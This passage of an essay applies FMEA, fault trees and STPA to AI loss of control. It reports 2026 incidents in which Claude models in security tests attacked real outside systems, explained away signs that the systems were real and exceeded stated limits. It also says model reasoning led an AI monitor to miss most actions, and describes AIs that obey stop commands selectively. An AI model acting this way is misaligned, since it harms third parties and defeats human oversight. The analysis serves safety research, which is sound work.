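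They also had no operational data, so the patterns are plausible but unconfirmed. FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed, and it assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. An agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitor would violate that assumption.

### Why might a stop command fail?

Delay is only one reason why people might be unable to stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to organise the other reasons. It models control as a loop in which a person gives commands, something carries them out, the AI operates within the process that the person is trying to control, and sensors report back. The paper then examines how an advanced AI could make each part of the loop fail.

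The person may have bad rules for deciding when to intervene, or rules that were good until the AI changed. The AI may process information much faster than the person can, or know much more. The company may depend on the AI so heavily that nobody wants to switch it off. In one example, an AI has different goals from those its designers intended, and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals.

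The result is a table that people can read in either direction. An engineer starts from a hazard and looks up possible causes, while a regulator can start from a property of AI, such as its speed, and see what it might lead to. The table serves as a list of prompts, like the guide words in a HAZOP, so engineers still have to derive the requirements. For the AI that obeys selectively, one might be:

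> When the safety team stops an agent, a system that the agent cannot change shall end all the agent's processes, including any it has started elsewhere, and cancel its passwords and access keys within ten seconds.

A tester can check this with a program that ignores stop signals and starts copies of itself. The test covers two of the causes that Carlucci and colleagues list: a shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation, and processes that keep running after the shutdown.

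Barrett and colleagues cover only systems in operation, and leave out groups of AI agents and AI that changes its own training. They do not compare STPA with other methods, and they leave open whether it would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to draw one might at least show designers that they shouldn't build it.

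### Do the safeguards fail together?

Because any one safeguard can fail, developers use several, an approach called defence in depth. It depends on the same property as the train's two speed sensors, that no single cause can defeat them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave as intended, have this property.

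In one example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and always fail together, are worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

They chose seven techniques:

- **Human feedback (RLHF).** People rate a model's outputs, and training steers it towards the ones they prefer.
- **AI feedback (RLAIF).** Another model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation.** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the result will be better than the supervisor.
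- **Debate.** Two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI.** This is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits a hard task among weaker models, and developers train a stronger model on the combined result.

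Dung and Mai then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. They call these conditions "failure modes", although in the terms used here they are closer to causes. In the table, "yes" means that the technique may fail under the condition:

| Technique | Developers won't pay for safety | Abilities become extreme or jump | Models feign good behaviour early in training | Models collude | Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Training generalises dangerously |
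|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

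Of the 49 entries, 27 are "yes" and three are unclear. The first three techniques account for 17 of the 27, and five conditions could defeat all three. This overlap is unsurprising because all three use someone's judgement of a model's outputs to adjust it after it has learned most of its abilities. Using them together therefore probably gives less protection than using three techniques with different weaknesses.

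Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three is highly risky. They recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two have nearly opposite weaknesses. According to the table, the only condition that clearly causes both to fail is dangerous generalisation, where a model that behaves well in training behaves harmfully in new situations.

The table can also serve as a fault tree, although Dung and Mai don't use it that way. If a developer could combine all seven techniques, and "yes" meant certain failure and "?" meant no failure, no single condition would defeat all seven, but one pair would: dangerous generalisation and developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. Dangerous generalisation defeats every technique except Scientist AI, which developers won't build if they are unwilling to make those sacrifices. Dung and Mai expect private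 companies to be unwilling, for fear of falling behind. If they are right, the second condition already holds, and dangerous generalisation would be enough to defeat all seven techniques.

This result depends on uncertain table entries. According to the paper's text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but it is listed in the table as not prone to them. Extreme abilities could also defeat Scientist AI according to the text, but the table has a question mark there. If we follow the text instead, there are three dangerous pairs, because an extreme jump in abilities combined with either early deception or dangerous generalisation would also defeat all seven.

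A more basic limitation is that "yes" in the table means only a non-negligible chance of failure. Suppose some condition holds 10% of the time, and three techniques each fail independently half the time when it holds and 1% of the time otherwise. All three then fail together in about 1.25% of cases. If all three always failed when the condition held, they would fail together in at least 10% of cases, but the table would contain the same three entries.

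The table can therefore show where independence is doubtful, but it cannot show that two techniques are independent. It contains the judgements of two researchers about seven conditions, and Dung and Mai themselves call the analysis exploratory and not exhaustive. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm from a misaligned model, which may have quite different weaknesses. A developer could use the table to decide what to test:

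> Before the company counts two safeguards as separate layers, it shall list the conditions that could defeat either one, create each condition in a test, and measure how often both safeguards fail.

### A simulation connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered that its security tests had depended on too few safeguards. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude models attacked real organisations' systems in seven test runs, which Anthropic grouped into four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

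One outside partner had built all the tests. The first incident happened in January, but the company began searching for such cases only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic at first described the events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

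The derivation that follows is the author's own, not Anthropic's, and uses only the published facts.

In an FMEA row for the barrier between the test environment and the internet, the failure mode is that the barrier lets traffic through while everyone believes it is closed. Nobody would notice this failure, so the row needs a way to detect it. Before each run, a small program inside the environment should try to reach an outside address, and the run must not start if the program gets an answer. Someone tests this check by opening the connection on purpose.

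**Fault tree.** The top event is that a model enters an outside system during a test:

- A model enters an outside system during a test (AND)
  - The environment is connected to the internet (OR)
    - Someone has configured it wrongly
    - The model has broken out
  - The model attacks a system that is not part of the exercise
  - Nobody stops it in time

All three safeguards under the AND gate (the barrier, the model's judgement and the people watching) depended on the belief that the environment was closed, though the gate suggests they are separate. That belief was false, and it weakened all three. Because of it, the instructions told the model that there was no internet, which made real systems look like part of the exercise. The models also ran without the usual safeguards, which Anthropic says is safe only if the test is properly contained.

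Anthropic found another shared failure when it later tested whether one of its monitors, itself an AI model, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor probably needed the reasoning, since it raised an alert only because the model had mentioned the harm it was causing. The safest requirement is to run two monitors, one that is given the reasoning and one that is not, and to act if either raises an alert.

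The partner may also be a common cause of failures across developers, since one mistake at a supplier can affect every developer that relies on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a supply-chain problem and cites earlier reports of breaches at three laboratories linked to one vendor.

In STPA, the hazard is that a model instructed to attack can reach systems whose owners have not agreed to be attacked. One unsafe control action is to start a run while the connection is open. Anthropic traces this mistake to a misunderstanding with its partner, so a requirement should name the person who confirms that the environment is closed. Another is to let a run continue once its target is out of reach, because the model may then look for a different target, as it did in several of these runs. The fourth incident also involved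 a missing command, since according to Anthropic the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It also published new rules for its partners and said that it follows them itself. The table compares the company's announced measures with the derived requirements:

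| Derived requirement | Method | Anthropic's published measures |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks before each run that the environment is closed | FMEA | Testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation |
| Monitoring does not rely on the environment being closed | Fault tree | A live monitor blocks the action and ends the task if a model unexpectedly gets internet access |
| One monitor judges actions without seeing the model's reasoning | Fault tree | No such rule, but Anthropic plans to make its monitoring harder to mislead |
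| A named person confirms that the environment is closed | STPA | The rules assign checks to the partner, but to no particular person |
| The run ends if the target goes out of reach | STPA | Testers must confirm beforehand that the task is solvable |
| The model can end the run and alert someone | STPA | Only for supervised attempts to escape, where the model must stop and report |

Anthropic arrived at much of this list without any of the three methods, so the methods were not essential after the event. They might have been more useful before it, but a comparison made with hindsight can't show whether they would have been. The requirements that go beyond Anthropic's list mostly concern shared failures and responsibility.

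Anthropic also requires every prompt to state which systems are off limits. This is sensible but not enough. In a simulated test where the only solution lay outside the stated limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved this way about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. Until someone establishes that they do, the barrier and the monitors have to work even if the model ignores its instructions.

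### Where would the numbers come from?

The fault tree above contains no probabilities. In probabilistic risk assessment, which is common in the nuclear industry, engineers estimate a probability for each event and calculate the total risk. In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published an early fault tree intended as a basis for such calculations in AI. It covers a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people, and its structure comes from existing writing on the subject. Drawing such a tree helps people see which events they disagree about, but it doesn't show how likely those events are.

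More recent work has concentrated on misuse, where there is more evidence. Carlucci and colleagues describe a 2025 project by SaferAI, a French organisation, on the risk that criminals use AI for cyberattacks. The project could use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps in known attacks, and decades of records on how attackers behave. They argue that every stage of this approach fails for loss of control, because there is no agreed list of steps, there has never been a catastrophe to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

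A record of zero catastrophes is limited evidence that the risk is low. If ten companies had each used capable agents for three years without a catastrophe, a total of 30 company-years, the annual chance of one at each company could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes that the companies are independent and that the risk stays constant, although the models become more capable every year.

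The incidents of 2026 provide some numbers, but these depend heavily on the circumstances. Anthropic first found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In the simulated test with no permitted solution, the same kind of behaviour appeared in 30% to 80% of attempts. The first rate is so low mostly because few runs combined an open connection with a reason to leave the exercise. A company that used it as "the probability that Claude attacks an outside system" would badly underestimate the danger in runs that had both. The count of six was also incomplete, because the first search missed the fourth incident.

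Such figures are more useful for comparing safeguards. Suppose one run in 1,000 has an open connection and no permitted solution, the model attacks in 80% of those runs, and the monitor misses half of the attacks. Then 4 runs in 10,000 end in a break-in. Replacing the model with one that attacks in 30% of those runs reduces this to 1.5 in 10,000, while adding a check that catches 99% of open connections reduces it to 0.04 in 10,000. Even if each estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the check is still the better safeguard to add first.

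Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers want new forms of probabilistic risk assessment for AI, while others prefer methods such as STPA. Developers can reasonably use both, as long as they don't present a guess about the likelihood of catastrophe as a measured failure rate. For now, a fault tree without probabilities is probably more valuable than one with them, because it can still show that several safeguards depend on the same assumption.

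### What the law asks for

Laws on frontier AI require developers to look for risks but give little detail on how. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and to assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. According to Carlucci and colleagues, developers must also produce quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

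The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, explicitly covers loss of control. In the wording Barrett and colleagues quote, this means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This could almost be the top event of a fault tree, but "reliably" would need to be defined first.

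Neither SB 53 nor the Code prescribes FMEA, fault trees or STPA. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods of modelling risk and leaves the choice to the developer. Carlucci and colleagues add that general-purpose AI has no established risk management standard to guide that choice. Leaving it open is defensible because no method has been shown to find every hazard, but it makes a superficial analysis hard to challenge. A regulator could ask each developer to state which methods it used and who carried them out, without prescribing the methods.

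A published framework also can't show whether the safeguards still work a year later. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to report figures regularly, such as how much agent activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would see the details in confidence. Reporting coverage might have exposed the weakness behind the 2026 incidents. Anthropic was monitoring its internal coding agents, but it later admitted that for most security tests it only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards.
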